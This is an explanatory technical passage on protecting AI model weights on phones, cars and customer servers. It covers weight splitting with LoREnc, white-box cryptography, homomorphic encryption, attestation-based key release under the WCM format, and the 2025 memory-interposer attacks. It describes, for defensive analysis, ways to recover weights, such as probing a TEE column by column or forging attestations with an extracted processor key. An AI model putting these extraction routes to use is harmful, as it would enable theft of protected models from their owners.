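L is also compact, because both its rows are the same. Any rank-1 matrix is a single column multiplied by a single row. LoREnc normally removes the four strongest components, so L has rank 4. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, L can be stored as 32,768 numbers, or 0.2% of the 16.8 million in the full matrix.

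The scheme assumes that customers use the model with an adapter. For each adapter, the developer prepares the files as follows:

1. Remove L from the model's weights and put W − L on the device.
2. Add L to the changes that the adapter makes.
3. Separate the four strongest components of this sum. These are the key, which the device keeps in a TEE or similar protected storage.
4. Disguise the remainder with a random rotation and store it as an ordinary-looking adapter file.

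When an authorized app runs the model, the pieces add up again:

(W − L) + stored adapter + key = W + original adapter

### Quality, cost and recovery attacks

Without the key, the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 produced shapeless patterns. Its CLIP score, which measures how well a picture matches the prompt, fell from 0.267 to 0.118. Perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text, rose without the key by 120 for GPT-2 and by 8,793 for Llama 3. GPT-2 kept repeating the same word and a quotation mark. With the key and an adapter, the increase in perplexity was 0.000 for both language models.

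Removing four components is not always enough. Sana-0.6B, a compact image generator, still generated recognizable images of dogs and aeroplanes after that, so Ahn and colleagues had to remove 16.

Protecting Stable Diffusion with four components added 0.19% to the number of weights and 0.40% to the computation. On a Samsung phone, one part of the model took 0.463 seconds instead of 0.462. With 16 components, the same part took 19% longer. The time for a complete picture is unknown because the whole model did not fit in the phone's memory.

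The researchers tried two ways of recovering the model without the key. First they retrained the damaged Stable Diffusion on new pictures, going through them once:

| Training pictures | CLIP score with LoREnc | CLIP score with NNSplitter, an earlier scheme |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.118 | 0.187 |
| 100 | 0.137 | 0.240 |
| 1,000 | 0.159 | 0.267 |
| 10,000 | 0.211 | 0.267 |
| 100,000 | 0.231 | 0.251 |

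LoREnc held up better, but training on 100,000 pictures still recovered three quarters of the lost quality. Ahn and colleagues describe the result as far below the original. A thief who trained for longer might get closer, and would be satisfied with imperfect pictures.

The second attack, Spectral DeTuning, compares several adapted versions of a model to recover the weights they share. It failed against LoREnc's stored files, even with many adapters. The researchers didn't report trying the method that defeated the split models. If the protected model is a fine-tuned public one, its strongest components are probably close to the public model's, so a thief could compute those from the public model and add them back.

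### After one authorized run

LoREnc's threat model excludes an attacker who gets the key. This leaves out most of the problem on a compromised device, because the app has to use the key for every request.

If the app copies the key into ordinary memory, the attacker can copy it from there and add it to the stored files. This gives the attacker W plus the adapter, a complete working model and the product that the customer paid for and the thief wants. Ahn and colleagues stress that even an authorized user never sees W itself, since the device never has L alone. But someone who obtains the keys for several adapters has several intact adapted versions of the same model, which are what Spectral DeTuning needs to recover W.

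The TEE could instead keep the key and use it to do the multiplication. The rest of the model runs outside, so the TEE would have to accept inputs from there and return the results. In the small example, an attacker who sends (1, 0) gets back (4.5, 4.5), the first column of L. Sending (0, 1) reveals the second. For a layer with 4,096 inputs, 4,096 such requests reveal the whole missing piece. An attacker who only watches could recover it from about 4,096 tokens of ordinary use, or some 3,000 words, if the inputs differ enough from one another. The TEE could hide the results by doing the following steps itself, but then more and more of the model would have to move inside.

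LoREnc therefore has roughly the same effect as the TPM design. It makes copied model files much less useful to someone without an authorized device, and it adds very little overhead.

### Hiding a key in program code

White-box cryptography is meant to protect a key from someone who can read and run the program that contains it. Companies use it in software that has no access to secure hardware, such as some video players.

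AES mixes each byte of data with a byte of the key, k, then looks up the result in a fixed public table, S. A white-box version combines the two steps into a new table:

T(x) = S(x XOR k)

The program contains T but not k. This is not yet secure, because anyone can read T(0), which equals S(k), and use the public table to find k. The designer therefore scrambles the output of each table in a secret way that the next table undoes. Chow and colleagues published the first such version of AES in 2002, and Billet, Gilbert and Ech-Chatbi broke it two years later.

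The public contests known as WhibOx have tested newer designs. Participants submit programs with a hidden key, and others try to extract it.

| Contest | Task | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | AES encryption | Participants broke all 94 programs; the best one lasted 28 days |
| 2019 | AES encryption | Three programs survived the contest; Goubin, Rivain and Wang broke them in 2020 |
| 2021 | Digital signatures (ECDSA) | No program lasted more than two days |

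Attackers can often find the key without understanding the code. They record the values it reads and writes over many runs and look for statistical traces of the key, much as they would analyse a chip's power use. Commercial products may last longer than contest entries, because contest entries have to meet limits on size and speed, while products add other defences and change their keys in updates. But no published design has a good enough record to be trusted with a model that must stay secret for years.

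Even a perfectly hidden key would not protect a model, because an attacker could still copy the decrypted weights from memory or run the whole decryption program on another device. Bang and Lee suggest combining white-box techniques with their TPM design to make layers captured from memory harder to reuse, but they leave this for future work and note that the techniques have known weaknesses.

### The limits of obfuscating whole programs

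A more ambitious idea is to obfuscate the entire program, including the model, so that people can run it but learn nothing more from its code than from its outputs. In 2001, Barak and colleagues defined this goal precisely and proved that no obfuscator can achieve it for every program.

Their proof constructs a program that no one can protect. The program contains a secret password, a secret reply and a third secret. If someone enters the password, it returns the reply. If someone enters another program, it runs that program on the password and reveals the third secret if the output matches the reply.

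A person who can only send inputs has almost no chance of guessing the password or writing a program that passes the test. But a person who has the code can give the program its own code as input. The program passes the test because it replies correctly to its own password, so it reveals the secret. No amount of obfuscation prevents this, because the obfuscated version must still behave the same way.

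The result rules out a method that works for every program, but it doesn't show that AES or a language model is impossible to obfuscate. Researchers know how to obfuscate some simple programs, such as one that checks a password. The 2001 paper also introduced a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation. Given two programs of the same size that always produce the same answers, nobody should be able to tell which one an obfuscated version came from. In 2020, Jain, Lin and Sahai showed how to achieve this under well-studied assumptions, but their method is far too slow for practical programs. Indistinguishability obfuscation also doesn't directly guarantee that a particular secret, such as a weight, stays hidden.

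Even ideal obfuscation would not prevent copying. A thief could not read or retrain the weights, but could run the obfuscated model on any number of other devices without paying.

### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The result is also encrypted, and anyone with the key can decrypt it to get the correct answer. In principle, a phone could run a model this way without its weights ever appearing in plaintext.

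Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A First Look At Efficient And Secure On-Device LLM Inference*, measured the cost on a laptop processor. They timed one self-attention step, the part of a layer that relates a token to earlier ones, for a single token:

| Size of the step | Unencrypted | TenSEAL library | Concrete ML library |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in GPT-2 | 0.00008 s | 4.5 s | 183 s |
| As in Llama 2 7B | 0.00018 s | 25.6 s | 867 s |

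For Llama 2 7B, the faster library was about 140,000 times slower than ordinary computation. The model has 32 layers, so the attention steps alone would take nearly 14 minutes per token.

Yang and colleagues proposed KV-Shield to protect users' conversations, not model weights, from malicious software that reads leftover data in the graphics processor. KV-Shield shuffles the columns of the weight matrices that produce the KV cache, so the cache is shuffled too. The TEE then restores the correct order in the result of each attention step. Yang and colleagues argue that an attacker can't reconstruct the conversation from the shuffled cache, but they did not test this with an attack.

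KV-Shield was also slow in the researchers' emulated TEE. At the size of Llama 2 7B, shuffling one layer's weights at startup took 84 seconds, and restoring each result took 4.3 seconds. For 32 layers, that comes to 45 minutes at startup and more than two minutes per token. The researchers had used simple loops and expected to improve on these times.

Homomorphic encryption has become much faster since. In 2025, Moon, Yoo and colleagues reported that their system, THOR, ran BERT-base on encrypted text in about 10 minutes on a single graphics processor. But BERT-base has only 110 million weights, and an 8-billion-weight model has over 70 times as many. BERT-base also classifies text in one pass, whereas a chatbot needs a pass for every token it writes. THOR encrypts the user's text but not the weights, and encrypting both would take longer. In February 2026, Saini and colleagues still considered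 homomorphic encryption too slow for most interactive language models.

Faster computers would not solve the problem of protecting the key. If the developer encrypts the weights, the answer is encrypted with the same key. A phone that has the key can read the answer, but its owner can also use the key to decrypt the weights. If the developer keeps the key, the phone has to send every answer to the developer's server for decryption, so the model no longer works offline. The server would also have to check that what it decrypts is really an answer, because a dishonest owner could send it a piece of the encrypted weights instead.

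## Releasing keys to machines a customer controls, and physical attacks on them

Data centres have isolation hardware that phones lack. Recent Intel and AMD server processors can run virtual machines whose memory the server's operating system can't read. Some NVIDIA graphics processors can work with these virtual machines, so even a very large model can run with this protection. An AI company can therefore install an encrypted model on a customer's servers and withhold the key until the servers prove which software they are running.

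In September 2026, OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing software, published the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), an open format for such arrangements. Its exchange of evidence and keys closes several obvious loopholes. But the evidence depends on a signing key inside the processor, and in 2025 researchers extracted such keys with equipment that cost less than $1,000.

### What each party must not get

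Suppose a hospital wants to run an AI company's 400-gigabyte medical model on its own servers so patients' records stay in the building. The hospital controls the operating system, the network and the server room, but the AI company doesn't want anyone there to copy the weights. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique described the aim in Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*: "WCM protects the model from the customer."

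NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* sets out how the parties to such a deployment can divide the work. Applied to the hospital, the main roles are these:

| Party | In the example | Trusted to | Must not get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The AI company | Define the approved software | The hospital's stored data and logs |
| Data owner | The hospital | Decide which data the model receives and which logs to keep | The readable weights or their key |
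| Platform operator | The hospital's IT department | Keep the servers running and start the software correctly | The readable weights, their key or the contents of protected memory |
| Key-release authority | Whoever runs the key server | Enforce the release rules and record each release | Control of the hospital's servers |

The key server, or key broker, has to be outside the hospital's control, since a hospital that ran its own broker could send itself the key. The broker's operator, which WCM calls the custodian, could be the AI company or a third party that both sides trust. NVIDIA acknowledges that its design offers no protection if the broker's administrator is compromised.

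The hospital takes a risk too, because the AI company supplies the software that will read patients' records. NVIDIA's design doesn't protect against a malicious software image from the model provider. The hospital can block the protected machine's outside connections, and NVIDIA suggests the parties agree in advance on network paths and logging rules. The hospital may also want an outside expert to inspect the source code.

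### From challenge to key

The AI company and the custodian first sign a manifest for the model. It identifies the weights, lists the measurements (hashes) of the software that may run them, and specifies what evidence the hardware must supply. The AI company then sends the encrypted model to the hospital. Each time the model starts, the exchange goes like this:

1. The hospital starts the approved software in a TEE. The software asks the broker for a challenge, a value that the broker will accept only once.
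2. The processor signs an attestation that covers the challenge, the software's measurement and the public half of a temporary key pair, called the transport key.
3. If the manifest requires a protected graphics processor, that chip supplies signed evidence too.
4. The broker checks the signatures, the certificates behind them, whether anyone has revoked those certificates, and whether the challenge is current. It also checks that the measurement is on the manifest's list.
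5. If everything matches, the broker encrypts the model key with the transport key and sends it. Only the software that has the private half can open it.
6. The software decrypts the weights in protected memory and begins answering questions.

The challenge, like the random number in Samsung's check on phones, stops the hospital from reusing an old attestation. The transport key ties the attestation to one running program, as the connection's key does for an Arm realm. If an attacker on another machine forwards a genuine server's attestation, only the genuine server can decrypt the model key that comes back.

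The broker also needs its own record of which manifest to trust. An attacker could write a manifest that approves altered software and sign it with their own keys, and the signatures would be mathematically valid. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, an article by Siddique, explains that the broker therefore fixes the manifest's identity in advance and doesn't accept one from the requester.

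Evidence from the graphics processor matters because the weights don't stay in the main processor's memory. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (2026) warns that an unprotected path to an accelerator may let a privileged user of the server read the decrypted weights. Even a perfect attestation from the main processor would not reveal that the path was unprotected.

Software with an approved measurement can still leak the weights. If it has a function for exporting them, perhaps left over from testing, the hospital can use that function after a legitimate key release. Siddique's article acknowledges this and advises reviewing the software for ways to export weights or keys. One useful precaution, described in Anthropic's paper on confidential inference, is to disable breakpoints, traces and other debugging features inside the protected environment. That paper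 covers only the time when the model is running, so it leaves out thefts that bypass the customer's servers, such as theft from a badly secured backup of the weights.

WCM is one form of a more general arrangement. In an IETF draft on credentials for attested programs, a key broker is the relying party, meaning it acts on the result of an attestation. Another service can check the evidence, so the broker doesn't have to interpret every manufacturer's evidence itself. That service becomes part of the trusted computing base, because if it wrongly approves a server, the broker will send that server the key.

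### Withdrawing access

WCM requires the software to renew its permission at agreed intervals, and to stop answering and wipe the model key if it can't. The AI company can withdraw access by having the broker refuse the next renewal, for instance after someone finds a security hole in the approved software.

The length of each permission is a compromise between withdrawing access quickly and keeping the model running when the broker breaks down. Suppose each permission lasts 60 minutes and the software renews it every 20. If the AI company withdraws access just after a renewal, the hospital can use the model for up to another hour. If the broker breaks down just before a renewal is due, the hospital has 40 minutes before the model stops. A permission that lasted a week would make breakdowns almost harmless, but a hospital with vulnerable software could keep using the model for days after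 the company withdrew access.

A 40-minute margin may be too short for a hospital, where a doctor might lose a tool in the middle of a shift. The developers who reported trouble with Apple's key server lost only a feature in an app. After the broker recovers, the software also has to reload the model, and reading 400 gigabytes at 5 gigabytes a second takes 80 seconds.

The software enforces its own time limit, which only works if it has a clock that the hospital can't stop. It must also erase the decrypted weights, since wiping the 32-byte key leaves 400 gigabytes of plaintext in memory. Siddique warns that a change of state in the Python code doesn't prove that a real server has erased anything. Developers have to connect the time limit to the software that runs the model and test that the memory is clear.

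As with Samsung's service, withdrawal can't undo an earlier theft. Even an attacker who has copied only the model key can use it to decrypt the file still on the hospital's disks.

Some customers want to run a model with no outside connection. Microsoft notes that such sites can't rely on live revocation, so they have to check and enforce the rules locally, and should postpone risky operations when the hardware can't supply acceptable evidence. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security adds that working offline can delay security updates. Under WCM, an isolated hospital's permission would eventually expire, so the AI company would have to allow long intervals or install a broker on site, where the hospital would have physical control of it too.

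### Microsoft's more general advice

Microsoft's post appeared in the same month as WCM and recommends much the same thing. It describes the release of a sensitive asset as a renewable lease, which expires when fresh evidence no longer matches the approved state. The post covers more of the system than just the weights and their key, but it provides no file format or software.

According to Microsoft, the party releasing an asset should ask whether it trusts the machine and whether it trusts the files the machine will load. It can answer the first question through attestation, but the second requires provenance, a record of where each file came from and how it was built. In the hospital's case, a server could pass every hardware check and then load medical documents in which an attacker has planted false dosages. WCM addresses part of this problem by identifying the weights, and it can optionally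 link to the OpenSSF Model Signing scheme.

Microsoft extends the chain beyond a file's signature by requiring the computer that built the file to attest its own state, and so on back to hardware that the checker accepts. This would catch a file that a compromised build server had signed with a genuine key. It also adds machines to attest and lists of approved measurements to keep up to date.

To limit the damage from prompt injection, Microsoft recommends putting a separate program, called a mediator, between the model and its tools. If the hospital's model requests a change to a prescription, the mediator checks the request against fixed rules and supplies the credential needed for the change only if the rules allow it.

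### What OPAQUE tested on real hardware

OPAQUE's public demonstration doesn't use a TEE. According to Help Net Security, the broker and the protected software run together in one ordinary Python program, with artificial attestations and a placeholder key. OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on real chips, which makes three kinds of test in all:

| Test | What happened | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
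| OPAQUE's hardware runs | The exchange ran on an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor, and on separate AMD and Intel servers in the Azure and Google clouds | Real hardware, reported by OPAQUE |
| Public demonstration | The broker released the key for an approved measurement and refused it for a changed one | Artificial attestations, repeatable by anyone |
| Conformance suite | All 91 checks passed, in four levels of 32, 37, 12 and 10 | Artificial certificates, with no cryptographic check of graphics-processor evidence |

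The 91 checks cover the manifest's signatures, the decision to release a key, the rules that apply while the model runs, and records of models derived from the original. Someone writing another version of the software can use them to test whether it makes the same decisions. The Agentic AI Foundation article calls the run a self-test of the reference software, not an independent certification. A broker could pass all 91 checks and still accept a bad signature from a graphics processor, because none of them tests whether it rejects one.

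OPAQUE also says that two independent builds of its software kit produced identical output across 5,948 files. This helps users confirm that a published package matches its source code, but both builds will contain any mistake in that code. Having two teams independently write the software from the specification would test the design better.

The hardware runs are the most relevant evidence and the hardest for outsiders to check. Cloud servers are easier to protect than the hospital's machines because Microsoft and Google guard the buildings, so a customer can't walk in and open a machine.

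OPAQUE has a commercial interest in the standard's success. OPAQUE (2026) announced in February that it had raised $24 million at a valuation of about $300 million, and described its platform as the only one that gives companies verifiable proof of this kind. Intel Capital invested in the round, and Intel makes some of the processors whose signatures WCM relies on. These interests don't make the design wrong, and competitors can criticize it because the specification is open. The specification is still in preview, so a developer should wait for outside review before trusting it with a valuable model.

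### A valid signature from a stolen key

The broker has only a signed message as evidence that a genuine processor measured the server's software and is isolating it. That evidence is unreliable if someone has extracted a processor's signing key, because they can use the key to produce equally valid signatures elsewhere.

With the stolen key, an attacker can forge an attestation for a machine that has no protection. The attacker can include the broker's latest challenge, which makes the attestation current, along with an approved measurement, which isn't secret, and a transport key that the attacker created. The certificates are genuine, and nobody has revoked them because nobody knows about the theft. The broker then encrypts the model key for the attacker, who can decrypt all 400 gigabytes on an ordinary computer.

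Better signature checking would not help against physical attacks. Help Net Security describes this as a serious limit of WCM, and reports that OPAQUE refers readers to research on these attacks and doesn't claim to have solved the problem.

If the broker accepts any genuine Intel processor with current software, an attacker does not need to extract a key from one of the hospital's machines. They can buy a second-hand server, extract its key at home and use it to request a model meant for the hospital. The attacker would still need the encrypted file, but the scheme is supposed to protect the weights even when someone copies that file. A broker can reduce this danger by accepting only processors that the hospital has registered.

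Registration doesn't show who has had physical access to the processor. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on the Ethereum research forum, argues that people often confuse isolating a program, proving which program is running, and vouching for who has physical custody of the machine. It treats the last as a separate statement that has to accompany the attestation. In the hospital's case, an inspector might certify that a given server is in a locked cage with unbroken seals.

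The broker's log is a weak defence. A forged request looks like another start of a registered server, so an operator might notice a server that seems to start twice without stopping. But servers restart for ordinary reasons, and the attacker already has the model by the time anyone investigates.

### The memory-bus attacks of 2025

Three attacks published in 2025 exploited the way server TEEs encrypt memory. In each, researchers put a small circuit board, called an interposer, between the processor and its memory.

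| Attack | Type of memory | Cost of equipment | Protection affected | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | About $50 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Access to protected memory on Intel, and a way around attestation on AMD |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX | A key for signing attestations |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel attestation keys, and cryptographic keys from protected AMD machines |

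SGX protects a single program, while TDX and SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines, making them better suited to a language model and its supporting software. A team including researchers from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM, and researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap. Both attacks worked on DDR4, an older generation of memory.

*TEE.fail* extended these attacks to current servers. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the team, from Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix, used off-the-shelf electronics to inspect all the memory traffic in a DDR5 server. The attack also worked on AMD servers with Ciphertext Hiding, a feature that stops software on the server from reading even the encrypted form of a protected virtual machine's memory. The feature doesn't block an interposer, which reads the encrypted data from the wires.

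The weakness is in how the processor encrypts memory. In simplified form:

ciphertext = E(key, memory address, plaintext)

The memory encryption is deterministic, so if a program writes the same value to the same address twice, the same ciphertext appears on the wires twice. AES-GCM avoids this for stored files by using a new IV for each encryption. Someone who watches the memory traffic can recognize repeated values, and repetitions that occur while a program computes a signature can reveal its secret key. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, an article on the three attacks, identifies deterministic encryption as their common root cause.

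Intel's attestation has a further weakness because both SGX and TDX rely on one small Intel program. That program uses a key, certified by Intel for the individual machine, to vouch for the keys that sign attestations. TEE.fail extracted this certified key from a machine that Intel's own system rated as fully up to date. An attacker with the certified key could vouch for their own signing keys and produce any SGX or TDX attestation for software running with no protection. A broker that required the latest updates would have accepted these attestations.

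The attack also threatens models that run on graphics processors, although the interposer isn't connected to those chips. SecurityWeek reports that attackers can use the extracted keys to compromise NVIDIA's confidential computing. The graphics processor may be genuine and supply accurate evidence, but the broker also relies on the main processor's report of what software controls the graphics processor. If an attacker forges that report, the weights can go to software the attacker has altered.

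None of the three teams tried to recover a language model's weights. HyperTheft, a research attack from 2024, targeted weights directly, inferring them from patterns in encrypted memory. An attacker with a stolen attestation key doesn't need to reconstruct the weights, because the broker sends the key that decrypts an exact copy of them.

### Why the chip makers leave it unfixed

AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) confirms that TEE.fail compromised encrypted data, and says AMD plans no mitigation because SEV-SNP was not meant to resist physical attacks. Intel also published an advisory about TEE.fail, and had already said that its memory encryption doesn't protect against WireTap and Battering RAM. NVIDIA also says its design doesn't cover physical attacks or side channels.

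These replies are consistent with what the companies had promised. Confidential computing developed in rented data centres, where customers worry more about a dishonest administrator using software than one tampering with the hardware. WCM uses the same chips to keep out someone who may own the server. Excluding physical attacks therefore matters little to a cloud customer but removes much of the protection the AI company wants.

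A thorough fix would need new hardware. The processor could mix a counter into the encryption and raise it at every write, so equal values would no longer produce equal ciphertexts. But with an 8-byte counter for each 64 bytes of data, the counters for the hospital's 400-gigabyte model would take another 50 gigabytes of memory, and the processor would have to fetch them as well as the weights. An attacker could also put back old data together with its old counter, so the processor would need a check value on the chip that covers all the counters.

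Intel's first version of SGX worked roughly this way, but protected only about 128 megabytes. Intel dropped the counters on its servers to protect far more memory at an acceptable speed. Model weights might allow a compromise with less overhead, since they don't change while the model runs, and the processor could reserve the stronger encryption for signing keys and other small secrets. This would protect the attestation key, whose loss would do more damage, although an interposer might still reveal something about the rest.

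### A stolen phone, an owner's car and a guarded server room

Physical access sounds like a single condition, but it depends on who has the device, for how long, and whether anyone is watching.

Phone theft mainly puts the phone's owner at risk. The thief wants the messages, photos and bank details, and may have only a short time before the owner blocks the accounts. The theft hardly matters to the developer of a model on the phone, because an attacker who wants the weights can buy a phone and install the app. The 2025 attacks don't apply directly to phones, because they used the removable memory modules found in servers, and a phone's memory is usually soldered in place. But if the model ran in TrustZone, an attacker who reached the phone's memory chips would have no encryption to break.

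Microsoft counts vehicles among the places where AI now runs outside the provider's control. Suppose a carmaker installs the same driving model in a million cars. An owner can work on one car's computer unsupervised for years. The model has to run in tunnels and underground car parks, where there may be no connection, so the car can't rely on fetching the key from a broker every time it starts and must store it in some form. The owner risks voiding the warranty and perhaps breaking an expensive part, but, as with phones, needs only one successful attack to get the model that all the cars use.

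The carmaker can't fix a weakness in the chip with an update. Its best protection is to make extraction cost more than the model is worth to a thief, and to replace the model often enough that an old copy loses its value.

In a public cloud's data centre, an attacker has to get past guards and cameras, shut down a server, open it, fit the interposer and leave it there while the machine runs. Each step may leave a record. The cloud company also has a strong reason to prevent such attacks, because it could lose thousands of other customers. An attack that costs $1,000 elsewhere is still possible here, but it also needs an insider and some luck. The chip makers' exclusion of physical attacks is therefore fairly reasonable for a model on rented servers.

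The hospital's server room may have the same locks and cameras, but the guards work for the hospital. They protect the AI company from burglars and from a technician acting alone, but not from the hospital's management. The AI company's protection against management is a contract, which the hospital has reason to honor because it is easy to find and has a reputation to lose and money that a court could award. The AI company could also ask the hospital to rent space for the servers in a building that a third party guards, though the hospital would then give up the independence that made it want its own machines.

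Contracts are weaker protection when the customer is a government or a company that a government shields. Help Net Security lists sovereign clouds, which keep data and computing within one country's borders, among the settings where AI companies face pressure to hand over their weights. A sovereign cloud's operator may control the building, employ skilled engineers and have little to fear from a foreign court. A frontier model would be worth far more to the operator than the equipment for a physical attack costs, so an AI company that sends its weights there should assume that the operator can eventually get them.
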